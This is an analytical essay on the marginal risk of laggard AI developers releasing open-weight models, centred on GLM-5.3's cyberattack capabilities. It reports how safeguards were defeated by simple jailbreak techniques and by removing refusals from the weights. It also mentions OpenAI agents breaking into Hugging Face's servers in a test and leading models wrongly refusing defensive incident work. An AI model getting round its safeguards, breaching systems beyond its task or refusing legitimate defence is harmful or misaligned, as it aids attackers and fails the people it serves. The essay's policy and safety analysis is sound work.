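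Both experiments paired a safeguarded model with one that rarely or never refused, which differs slightly from Williams and colleagues' condition of two risky models of equal capability. There is reason to expect some benefit from combining those as well. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that a closed model can add to misuse even when open models perform about as well overall, because it may run on faster hardware, have better tools, or be stronger in a particular skill. That is an argument rather than a measurement, so I'd put less weight on it than on the two experiments.

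The experiments matter more when the leader is careful and the laggard is careless. The leader's release can then make the laggard's more harmful, because attackers can combine a capable model from one company with a model from the other that complies with harmful requests. The danger can also grow over time if the laggard has published its weights, because its model remains available and each better model from a leader may make the combination more useful. An assessment of marginal risk on the day of release would miss this later increase.

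A company that relies on these conditions must also know that the earlier model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues think companies may often lack this information. A competitor may exaggerate what its model can do or keep some safeguards secret. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections in 2025 before it had determined whether the model needed them.

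### The dispute over marginal risk

Some people object to the whole approach, however well a company applies it. In a 2026 post titled *marginal risk is bs*, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger imagines a laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance of causing a pandemic each month. The laboratory then learns that another one is equally careless. Krueger argues that nobody would accept this as a reason to continue, and that "everyone else is doing it" is a poor excuse for endangering people's lives.

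He also makes practical objections. With three to ten leading developers, one developer's share of the risk might be a tenth to a third of the total, which isn't a large enough reduction to make an unacceptable risk of extinction acceptable. A developer can satisfy a limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall speed. And if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%. He wants developers to agree not to build systems that pose unacceptable risks, and he thinks the concept of marginal risk makes this harder by treating everyone else's recklessness as given.

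One reader replied that Krueger had misunderstood the companies, because people who work on very advanced AI usually justify it by saying that their involvement improves the odds of a good outcome, not that they add little risk. Krueger answered that he was criticizing the concept's growing official role, regardless of what individuals believe.

A reply also challenged his arithmetic with a deliberately simple model. Each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone, and each such system has only a 10% chance of being safe. The first system to arrive decides the outcome for good, and if it is safe it prevents the others from doing harm. The chance of disaster is then:

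- with one developer, 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%;
- with two, (1 − 0.2²) × 0.9 = 86.4%;
- with three, (1 − 0.2³) × 0.9 = 89.28%.

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. Krueger conceded that his calculation had been naive and agreed to edit the post. He added, correctly, that the calculation works better when the risks are small. Two laboratories that each have an independent 1% chance of causing a pandemic have a combined chance of 1.99%, so the second adds almost as much as the first. With ten such laboratories the total is 9.6%, and the tenth still adds 0.91 points. In the reply's example, the third developer adds little only because disaster is already very likely without it.

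Krueger also accepted that the risks may be correlated. If developers all use similar technology and it turns out to be safe, it will probably be safe for most of them. An additional developer therefore adds less risk than it would if the risks were independent.

Much of this dispute comes from treating accidents and misuse as one kind of risk. Each laboratory can have its own accident, so accident risks add up. With misuse, a second model may only give the same attackers another way to do what they can already do, in which case it adds little risk. Biosecurity sometimes uses the same reasoning. Williams and colleagues note that if several laboratories already work with a virus, people may consider the added risk from one more to be relatively low. Those laboratories, however, work under strict outside supervision that AI developers mostly lack. Krueger's example is therefore a good reply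 to someone who uses marginal risk to excuse careless handling of a system that might escape, but a weaker reply to a laggard whose model duplicates one that attackers already have. Even that laggard has shown only that its model adds little risk, and whether anyone should be allowed to provide such a model is a separate question.

### When each contribution is enough

That separate question is hardest when several developers cause the same harm and no single developer's contribution makes a difference. Williams and colleagues compare this to the case of someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each mine's owner can truthfully say that if it alone had protected the worker, the other four mines would have caused the disease anyway. Under the usual legal test, a defendant caused a harm only if the harm would not have happened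 but for its conduct, so none of the owners caused the disease. Courts in some places therefore drop the test in such cases and hold every owner liable.

Suppose that five laggards release equally capable models without safeguards, and that attackers know about all five and gain nothing from combining them. Withdrawing one model would not reduce the risk, but nearly all the added risk would be gone if all five developers had kept their models behind good safeguards. A company deciding for itself and a government that can set rules for all five may therefore both correctly reach opposite conclusions from the same facts. For policy, the more useful baseline is what would happen if every developer covered by a rule followed it.

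Meta's safety framework of February 2025 comes close to the owners' position. As Williams and colleagues quote it, a model reaches the highest risk level only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this means that neither of two available models would qualify if each could make the same catastrophe possible. Williams and colleagues add that it is unclear how Meta applies the test.

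The order of release doesn't determine who is responsible for the risk either. In the first row of the earlier table, the first laggard adds 0.98 points of yearly risk. But if it expects a rival to release an equivalent model three months later, it can argue that it only brought the risk forward, and so added about 0.25 points in total. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns against counting competitors' expected models in this way, since each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. If the rival makes the same calculation about the first laggard, both models come out, even though each company might have held its own back if it had trusted the other to do the same.

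## How far behind are the laggards, and does a small lag stay small?

By most published measurements, the best open-weight models are three to seven months behind the leaders' best released models. Testers mostly study open-weight models because they can run them without the developer's help, so the figures are a less certain guide to laggards that keep their weights private.

### General ability

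Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the best open-weight models lagged the frontier by an average of three months on this index. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months for January to May 2026.

To get the later figure, the institute's researchers found the highest-scoring open-weight model on each day, then the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that model. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the test results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up with an older leading model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule favors open-weight models. Requiring them to have the higher score outright would make the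 average lag six months.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, illustrates the uncertainty. It scored 151.6, between OpenAI's GPT-5 (150.0), then eight months old, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), then five months old, but its plausible range ran from 148 to 159. The average gap between open and closed models was 8 points, about what OpenAI gained in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so a lag of four months is towards the low end of what the data support.

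The newest measurement puts the lag at about three months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between the release of each model's weights and the date a publicly available closed model first had the same score on an index from Artificial Analysis. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic released a model that scored as well. By 3 December nobody had published a better open-weight model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. Because the lag grows by a day each day until the next such release, figures from release days are lower than averages over time.

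Raschka's earlier figures show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in mid-2026. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December.

### Skill at cyberattack

The lag in a dangerous skill can differ from the lag in general capability. UK AISI tested two open-weight models in 2026, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts them four to seven months behind the frontier in cyber skills. AISI's internal tests had found a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

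The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The higher figure comes from simulated break-ins to company networks. In the 32-step simulation, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. The testers couldn't tell whether it lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that was not among the best at cyberattack, so its lag was probably longer than seven months. AISI treats the break-ins as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it had fewer of them.

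CAISI, whose results for GLM-5.2 were similar, used a method from educational testing, which gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of completing a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI estimated these abilities and difficulties from the results of 35 models on 15 sets of tests. This put all the models on one scale, so CAISI could find the older American model closest in ability to GLM-5.2.

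A single ability score hides large differences between tests. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, so there was no visible lag. On a private CAISI test, in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 scored 60.7% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.0%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on the private test.

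Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a public test, which raises its score more than its usefulness. Strong models also already score near the maximum on the science questions, so those questions can't distinguish between them. Epoch AI warns that its own index may understate the gap because open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests.

UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026 but did not estimate its lag in months. It did better than GLM-5.2 and completed the 32-step break-in once in ten attempts, while the two most capable publicly available closed models completed it six and seven times. On 41 tasks built around real browser flaws, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome. The best models did so on an average of 20 tasks.

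In October 2026, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's separate index of cyber skill. It matched closed models from six to seven months earlier, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. This lag is longer than the British figure for short tasks, but the tests differ, so it isn't evidence that the lag grew after July.

| Measurement | Skill | Months behind released models |
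|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | General | 3 |
| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4–7 |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | Cyber | 4 |
| Barry, GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 |

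### The months before release

All of these figures measure the lag from the date a leader releases a model, but the leader has the capability earlier. According to *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training the model. They also assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

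Suppose a leader finishes training a model and releases it 114 days later, and a laggard publishes the weights of an equally capable model 122 days after that release. The capability then existed for 236 days, nearly eight months, before anyone could use it without safeguards. The laggard's lag is a little shorter, because it also finished its model before publishing. If it waited 30 days to publish, it was 206 days behind the leader.

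The world may be getting more time before a new capability is freely available, even if the laggards are catching up just as fast. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which found that developers increasingly delay publishing a model's weights after announcing it, more and more for commercial reasons.

### How capabilities spread

Capabilities would spread even if nobody copied or stole anything, because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe this with a simple model:

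performance = f_a(f_h(investment))

The function f_h turns dollars into computing operations, and f_a turns operations into performance. Both improve over time, as chips become cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations.

Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years. Better algorithms halved the operations needed to recognise images at a fixed accuracy about every nine months. Together, these trends would halve the cost of a given level of performance every six and a half months, making it about 160 times cheaper after four years. The actual fall was slightly larger, with the cost of training a system to classify images with 93% accuracy dropping from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

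Pilz and colleagues distinguish two effects of this trend. The *access effect* is that more developers can afford a given capability. At the rate for images, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $28 million after one year and $8 million after two. The *performance effect* is that the same money buys a better model, so a developer that still has $100 million moves ahead again. Leaders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, while older capabilities spread to others.

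This supports the claim that leaders usually meet new dangers before laggards do, but a laggard that trains hard for one skill can come first in it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were training their open-weight models further on cyber tasks while some American companies slowed their releases. It also reports that GLM-5.3 beat leading American models on one test of finding known flaws.

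General progress in algorithms can't easily explain why the lag is so short. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of the computing operations that OpenAI used for GPT-5, yet the model came within two points of GPT-5's score less than six months later. If algorithms for language improved as fast as those for images, the operations needed to reach a given score would have fallen by only about a third in that time. Language algorithms may have improved faster, and Epoch labels its GPT-5 figure speculative. Even so, Moonshot probably had other help or found its own ways to train with less computation. The same estimates put both Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro below the European threshold of 10^25 operations.

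One source of help for laggards is *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. This works to some extent even when the better model has safeguards, as the experiment with dangerous chemistry showed. In July 2026, less than a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, the White House stepped up accusations that Chinese companies were distilling models improperly, and hinted at sanctions, @IT reports. The accusations don't establish how much distillation contributed to any particular model. But a developer can only distil a model that it can question, so a leader that restricts access to its best model makes that model harder to copy this way.

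Theft doesn't have that limit. A thief who takes a leader's weights has no lag for that model, and could take one the leader has never released. Stolen algorithms help less directly, since the thief still has to pay for training.

A laggard can also gain a lot without training a new model from scratch. Developers first train a model on a large body of text, which takes most of a typical budget, and then train it further on tasks and feedback, a stage called post-training. Z.ai wrote in its announcement of GLM-5.3 that "Scaling post-training is all we did" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). It reused the base of GLM-5.2 and announced the new model two months after releasing the old one.

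### What a constant lag means

Four months sounds short, but its importance depends on how fast the leaders are improving. If a leader's capability doubles every D months and a laggard is L months behind, the leader is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/D)

One measure of an AI model's capability is how long a human expert would need for the hardest tasks that the model completes half the time. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* applies this measure to cyberattack, and according to a summary of the paper, that time has doubled every 5.7 months for models released since 2024. Z.ai's GLM-5 was also 5.7 months behind, so the leading models could handle tasks that would take an expert twice as long. The table shows how this twofold gap changes with a longer lag or faster progress.

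| Lag | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 5.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2.3 |
| 10 months | 5.7 | 3.4 |

A leader that is 3.4 times as capable has an advantage, for example when it uses its model to look for flaws before an attacker does. But this does not stop the laggard from becoming dangerous. Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can do 16-hour tasks, the leader's model can do 4-hour tasks today, and capability doubles every four months. The leader reaches 16 hours in eight months. A laggard four months behind can do 2-hour tasks today and reaches 16 hours in twelve months. By then the leader's model can do 32-hour tasks, but the laggard's model is as dangerous as the leader's was four months earlier.

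The factor also assumes that everyone spends the same amount on running their models. When the researchers let GPT-5.3-Codex work through more text on the tasks it had failed, the length of task it could manage rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours, about as much as ten months of progress at the recent rate. An attacker with an older model might therefore make up for part of the lag by running it for longer, and older open-weight models are cheap to run. AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated break-in cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheaper model may not gain as much from running longer, since it may get stuck, but measuring the lag in months can still make a weaker model look less useful than it is.

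### Withheld capabilities keep arriving

Even if the lag stays constant, new capabilities keep coming within everyone's reach. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders, because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. About five months later, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, had strong capabilities of the same kind. Fasano and colleagues wrote the paper for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. By then the leaders had released newer models, and the laggards will presumably match those too.

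Suppose the leaders develop one new dangerous capability every six months, starting today, and withhold each one. If the lag is also six months, then after three years the leaders will have developed seven capabilities, and anyone will be able to use six of them without safeguards. If the lag is twelve months, anyone will be able to use five. Doubling the lag means that anyone can use one fewer capability at any given time, but the number still grows by two a year.

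Real progress comes in smaller and more frequent steps. Cloutier and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic together released a model every 51 days on average from late 2025, or about seven a year. Not every release adds a new dangerous skill, but skills can combine in ways that a list of separate capabilities misses. For example, a model that can find a flaw becomes more useful to an attacker once it can also plan the rest of the break-in.

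Capabilities also keep spreading after the first open-weight release, because at first relatively few people have the machines to run the largest models privately. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched frontier models' performance within a year. If that continues, a capability will reach well-equipped groups after a few months and people with a good home computer some months later. The number of people who could misuse it will grow even if no developer does anything new.

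### Will the lag grow or shrink?

Cloutier and colleagues argue that the lag is shrinking. They divide recent history into three eras, each beginning when a leader achieved something new, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the leader's first model in each. Open-weight models took about eight and a half months to match OpenAI's first model that reasoned at length before answering, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the current era of models that carry out long tasks by themselves. The catch-up time has roughly halved from each era to the next.

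The trend covers only three eras, and the result depends on which model begins each era and which tests define it. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on the tests Cloutier and colleagues chose, yet they prefer Claude Fable 5 for daily work. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* also reported a narrowing gap in November 2026, but it relied partly on Kimi K3.1 Pro beating GPT-6 Astra on a test of financial research, which is a narrow basis for a general conclusion.

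An earlier forecast shows that extrapolating such trends can be misleading. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking gap on one index, which put the gap at zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin meant the date as a joke, because the average gap across 18 separate tests had stayed flat at just under five months. On 3 December the gap was 93 days by Raschka's measure, which uses another index from the same company.

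There are also reasons to expect the lag to grow. Pilz and colleagues point out that leaders have raised their spending faster than others and can keep their best algorithms secret. AI could strengthen this advantage by doing more of the research, because a leader can use its newest model before anyone else can.

Suppose a leader and a laggard four months behind both double their capability every four months, and the leader then speeds up to doubling every two. After a year, the leader is 16 times as capable as the laggard, up from twice as capable at the start. The laggard has only reached the level the leader had eight months earlier, so the measured lag would be eight months. But at these rates the laggard would need another 16 months to reach the level the leader had at the end of that year. A measured lag shows how long past capabilities took to spread, so when leaders are speeding up,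 it understates how long the newest capabilities will take.

But AI should speed up a laggard's research too, once the laggard has a model as good as the one that sped up the leader's work and enough computing power to run many copies of it. In that case, the laggard follows the leader's path four months later. If capability is doubling every month by then, the leader is 16 times as capable as the laggard, but the laggard still crosses each danger threshold only four months after the leader.

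## What changes when a laggard publishes its model's weights?

A laggard that offers its model only through its own service can correct a mistake. If it finds that people are planning attacks with the model, it can close their accounts, strengthen the safeguards or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people run on their own machines. It can't see their questions or the model's answers, and it can't take the copies back.

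Some safeguards stay behind on the developer's servers, while others travel with the weights.

| Safeguard | On the developer's own service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of requests and monitoring of use | Covers every user | Absent, unless the user adds it |
| Identity checks and bans | Cover every user | Absent |
| Corrections and withdrawal | Reach everyone at once | Reach only those who choose to update |
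| Trained refusals | Work until someone gets round them | Present, but the user can remove them |
| Leaving dangerous material out of training | Works | Present, and harder to undo |

A missed danger therefore adds more risk when the developer has published the weights. Suppose a model adds 0.05 percentage points of catastrophic risk for every month that people can misuse it, and its developer discovers the problem after three months (both figures are invented). If the model runs only on the developer's own service, the developer repairs the safeguards at that point, and the mistake has added 0.15 points. If the weights are public, the risk continues until defenders remove the weakness or a riskier model makes this one irrelevant. If that takes 18 months from release, the same mistake adds 0.90 points. A laggard that plans to publish therefore has more reason to test its model than one that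 doesn't, especially since it will have less chance to learn from its users.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for about two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as its reason for delaying an open release, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026).

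Z.ai developed this skill deliberately. Axios reports that the company let the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* reports that Z.ai then screened risky requests, monitored the model's work, trained it to reject malicious tasks, and planned to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users. Of these protections, only the trained refusals remain in a downloaded copy. Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over how people changed or used the model after release.

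Z.ai delayed publishing the weights for two weeks, during which selected security partners had access to the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with the permanent one at OpenAI and Anthropic, which both require organisations to register before using the models most capable of cyberattack. The two-week delay adds little to a lead time of several months.

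Several organisations have since assessed Z.ai's GLM-5.3. On 17 September, CAISI called it the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far and placed it about four months behind the American frontier in cyber skills. Kumari (2026) points out in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that this comparison included American models available only to vetted users. CAISI had found the previous model, GLM-5.2, further behind in overall ability than in cyberattack, so a ranking by general ability would have understated the danger.

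Anthropic published the results of its own tests on 29 September. In the main test, models had to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into complete attacks. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected defenders in April, succeeded in 56, a difference that could easily be chance. In October the security research firm Irregular tried GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks, each with several dependent stages. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

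| Test | GLM-5.3 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Complete attacks on browser flaws (Anthropic) | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Taking full control of a program (Anthropic) | 4 of 100 tasks | Claude Mythos Preview: 6; GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: 0 |
| Finding known flaws (Z.ai) | 84.5% | Claude Mythos 5: 83.8% |
| Developing attacks from flaws (Z.ai) | 54.4% | Claude Mythos 5: 78.0% |
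| Multi-stage attacks on networks (Irregular) | 3 of 13 scenarios | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 in a different set |

GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the version of Mythos that Anthropic announced in April, but was still well behind the newer Mythos 5 at building attacks. Z.ai's scores put it slightly ahead at finding flaws, but nobody had independently verified them when Z.ai announced the model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* notes that the comparison with GPT-6 Astra is loose because the scenarios differed.

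The marginal risk from GLM-5.3 depends on how much more it helps attackers than the models they could already run without safeguards. GLM-5.2 had failed all 100 tasks in Anthropic's second test, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored zero. GLM-5.3's four successes are weak evidence by themselves, but CAISI and Irregular also ranked it above earlier open-weight models. Attackers could probably get help from GLM-5.3 that they couldn't get from any earlier freely available model.

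Some of the scores may overstate what the model can do with unfamiliar software. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Code memorized in training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Irregular has seen the same effect in closed models, so this casts more doubt on the absolute scores than on the comparison between models.

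Memorization is a less likely explanation for the results of Anthropic's experiments with human researchers. In one, GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer. The model worked for about a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built a working attack from public information about two known flaws. This took eight hours of the model's time and 20 minutes of a person's, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. These are single demonstrations by skilled people, and they don't show how often a less skilled person would succeed.

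Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells access to closed models, and Tom's Hardware notes that the company was considering a stock-market listing and that closed developers were losing customers to cheaper open models. Its claims about GLM-5.3's capabilities are still fairly reliable, because they broadly match those of CAISI, a government body. Readers have more reason to seek confirmation of its findings about the safeguards.

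### Removing the safeguards

GLM-5.3 refused when Anthropic's testers made a plainly malicious request, but Fasano and colleagues report that simple techniques defeated its safeguards in simulated tests. On the model as Z.ai released it, one technique worked 64% of the time and another 92%. After Anthropic altered the weights to remove its refusals, the model complied 100% of the time. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* rightly warns against reading the 100% figure as a failure rate for the unaltered model.

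The same techniques did not work against safeguarded Claude models, but that comparison mixes the quality of refusal training with the effect of publishing weights. The 64% figure mostly reflects how well Z.ai trained its model to refuse, and Z.ai could have improved that training and still published the weights. The 100% figure follows from publication. Outsiders don't have Claude's weights, so they can't alter them, however good or bad Claude's refusals are.

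Removing the refusals took about 2,200 hours of processor time and cost about $4,400, or $2 an hour. Anthropic thought an experienced group could do it for roughly a quarter of that, according to TecnoAndroid's *GLM-5.3 di Z.ai*. Tom's Hardware says the 2,200 hours were for the smaller Flash version, while TecnoAndroid and ITmedia say they were for GLM-5.3. In either case, the cost is a tiny fraction of what it takes to train such a model.

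The altered GLM-5.3 refused 2%, 3% and 12% of harmful requests on three standard tests. The original had refused more than 90% on the first two. ITmedia reports that the altered model did as well as the original on scientific ability and lost only a few per cent on some measures of cyber skill, so an attacker loses very little capability by using it.

Most attackers wouldn't have to spend the $4,400 or know how to alter a model, because they could download one that someone else had altered. Kumari reports that several developers published altered versions of GLM-5.3 within days of its release.

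Tech Against Terrorism, a British nonprofit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, found the same pattern across many models in October 2026. It tested 134 models with 627 requests that a terrorist might make. The National reports that 81 models gave at least one complete answer, 51 gave some useful advice, and two provisionally passed. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100. It also failed if it gave one complete, specific answer on a mass-casualty subject, even if it handled the other 626 requests safely.

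As released, open and closed models scored about the same, but all 13 models with their safeguards removed failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that one of Meta's small models, Llama 3.1 8B, fell from 97 points to about 3. Altered versions of popular open-weight models appeared online less than three days after release, and in one case within a day. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, hosted more than 29,000 collections that their makers advertised as uncensored or without safeguards.

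The test also showed that trained refusals depend heavily on what users say about themselves. Users who said they were terrorists got a usable answer in just under 2% of cases, while those who said they were safety researchers got one in 16.9%. Closed models have this weakness too, but their developers can at least look for users who abuse it.

Tech Against Terrorism says it tested what models would answer and did not measure how useful the answers would be to an attacker. An answer may be wrong, incomplete in practice or no better than search engine results. Apart from one extremist chatbot, the group found no evidence that terrorists were using these models. The results support the claim that removing safeguards is easy and common, but they provide little evidence about p, the chance that a person who gets such an answer causes a catastrophe.

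Evidence of real attacks is also sparse in cybersecurity. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream reported that somebody had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, but this was before Z.ai published GLM-5.3. The shortage of known cases is only weakly reassuring, because Z.ai has no way to discover what people do with their own copies of GLM-5.3 comparable to the way Anthropic can discover that a customer is misusing Claude.

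### Who can run a large model?

Running the strongest open-weight models takes expensive machines. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives the size of GLM-5.3 as 320 billion parameters, but eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* gives a base model of 700 billion. At one byte per parameter, a common format, the weights alone would fill 320 or 700 gigabytes of memory, while a good consumer graphics card has about 32.

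Tom's Hardware estimates that a suitable set of eight processors would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to buy, or about $30 an hour to rent. At 100 tokens a second (a token is a word or part of a word), producing 100 million tokens would take eleven and a half days and cost $8,422. It concludes from these figures that the danger is real but accessible to fewer people than Anthropic suggests.

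The estimate is probably too high for a determined group. It assumes that the machines produce one stream of text, but they normally handle many requests at once. Much of the text in this kind of work is also input, which a model processes faster than it generates output. Even without these savings, a week's rental costs about $5,100, which would deter a curious teenager but hardly an established criminal group. Attackers can also share one machine or pay someone else to run an altered model for them.

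Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that such groups are worth worrying about. Cybercrime already has specialists who sell access to networks, handle payments and trade in attack tools. Saxe expects privately run models to help with many of these tasks at once, with a few people supervising teams of AI agents that break into networks and extend their access. On this view, a weaker model that criminals can run in private matters more than a stronger one that they can't reach. Criminals also need less hardware over time, because smaller models catch up.

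### What is known about biology

Anthropic's report dealt with cyberattacks, where a tester can check within minutes whether an attack works. Nobody can safely do the same for a pathogen, so the evidence on biology is less direct. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 readily answered sensitive biological questions, which shows that its refusals were weak but not that its answers would have helped anyone.

Trials with novices give conflicting evidence. In the trial by Scale AI, SecureBio and their university partners, leading language models made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based biosecurity tasks. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 153 novices either language models and the internet or the internet alone, and had them attempt a series of laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus.

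Only 5.2% of novices with language models completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without. The group with language models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (somewhat less likely) to 2.62. The trial therefore rules out a tenfold benefit for novices but not a doubling.

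Neither trial settles how much a laggard's open model adds. Participants mostly used closed models, and open-weight models have since overtaken those of mid-2025. Novices are also only part of the concern, because someone with laboratory training may lack just one piece of knowledge that a model that refuses nothing could provide.

### The case for publishing

More than 70 companies defended open weights in a July 2026 letter. Meta and Nvidia, two of the largest American supporters of openness, argue that wide distribution speeds innovation and helps the United States keep its lead. Those are economic benefits, which a government may fairly weigh against risk. There are also arguments that openness reduces the risk itself.

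Defenders can use the same models as attackers. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers during a test. When Hugging Face investigated, the leading American models refused some of the work because their safeguards misclassified it as an attack. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2, a laggard's model with weaker safeguards, which helped contain the incident.

Z.ai responded to Anthropic within hours, stressing its models' usefulness to defenders. TecnoAndroid reports that Li Zixuan, who runs Z.ai's global operations, said companies widely use its models for defence and that GLM-5.3 had helped protect 389 open-source projects, finding 4,249 flaws. These are Z.ai's own counts, and the flaws it found may not have been fixed. Z.ai also objects to letting a few closed developers decide who gets the best defensive tools, since small security teams and volunteers who maintain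 open-source software could be left out.

Publication also lets outsiders check a developer's claims. Irregular tested the weights that Z.ai had officially released, and Anthropic could examine Z.ai's model in ways that Z.ai could not examine Claude. Much of the evidence against GLM-5.3 exists because its weights are public. A laggard that had equally poor safeguards but kept its weights private might attract far less criticism. But this scrutiny comes too late to prevent the release, and a developer could let independent testers examine the weights under controlled conditions first.

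A more pessimistic argument, made in Lawfare, is that keeping dangerous models from bad actors is an unwinnable battle, so governments should focus on better security and prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It is plausible that any given capability will eventually spread that widely. But when it does still matters, because better security takes time to build, and a laggard that publishes early leaves less time to build it.

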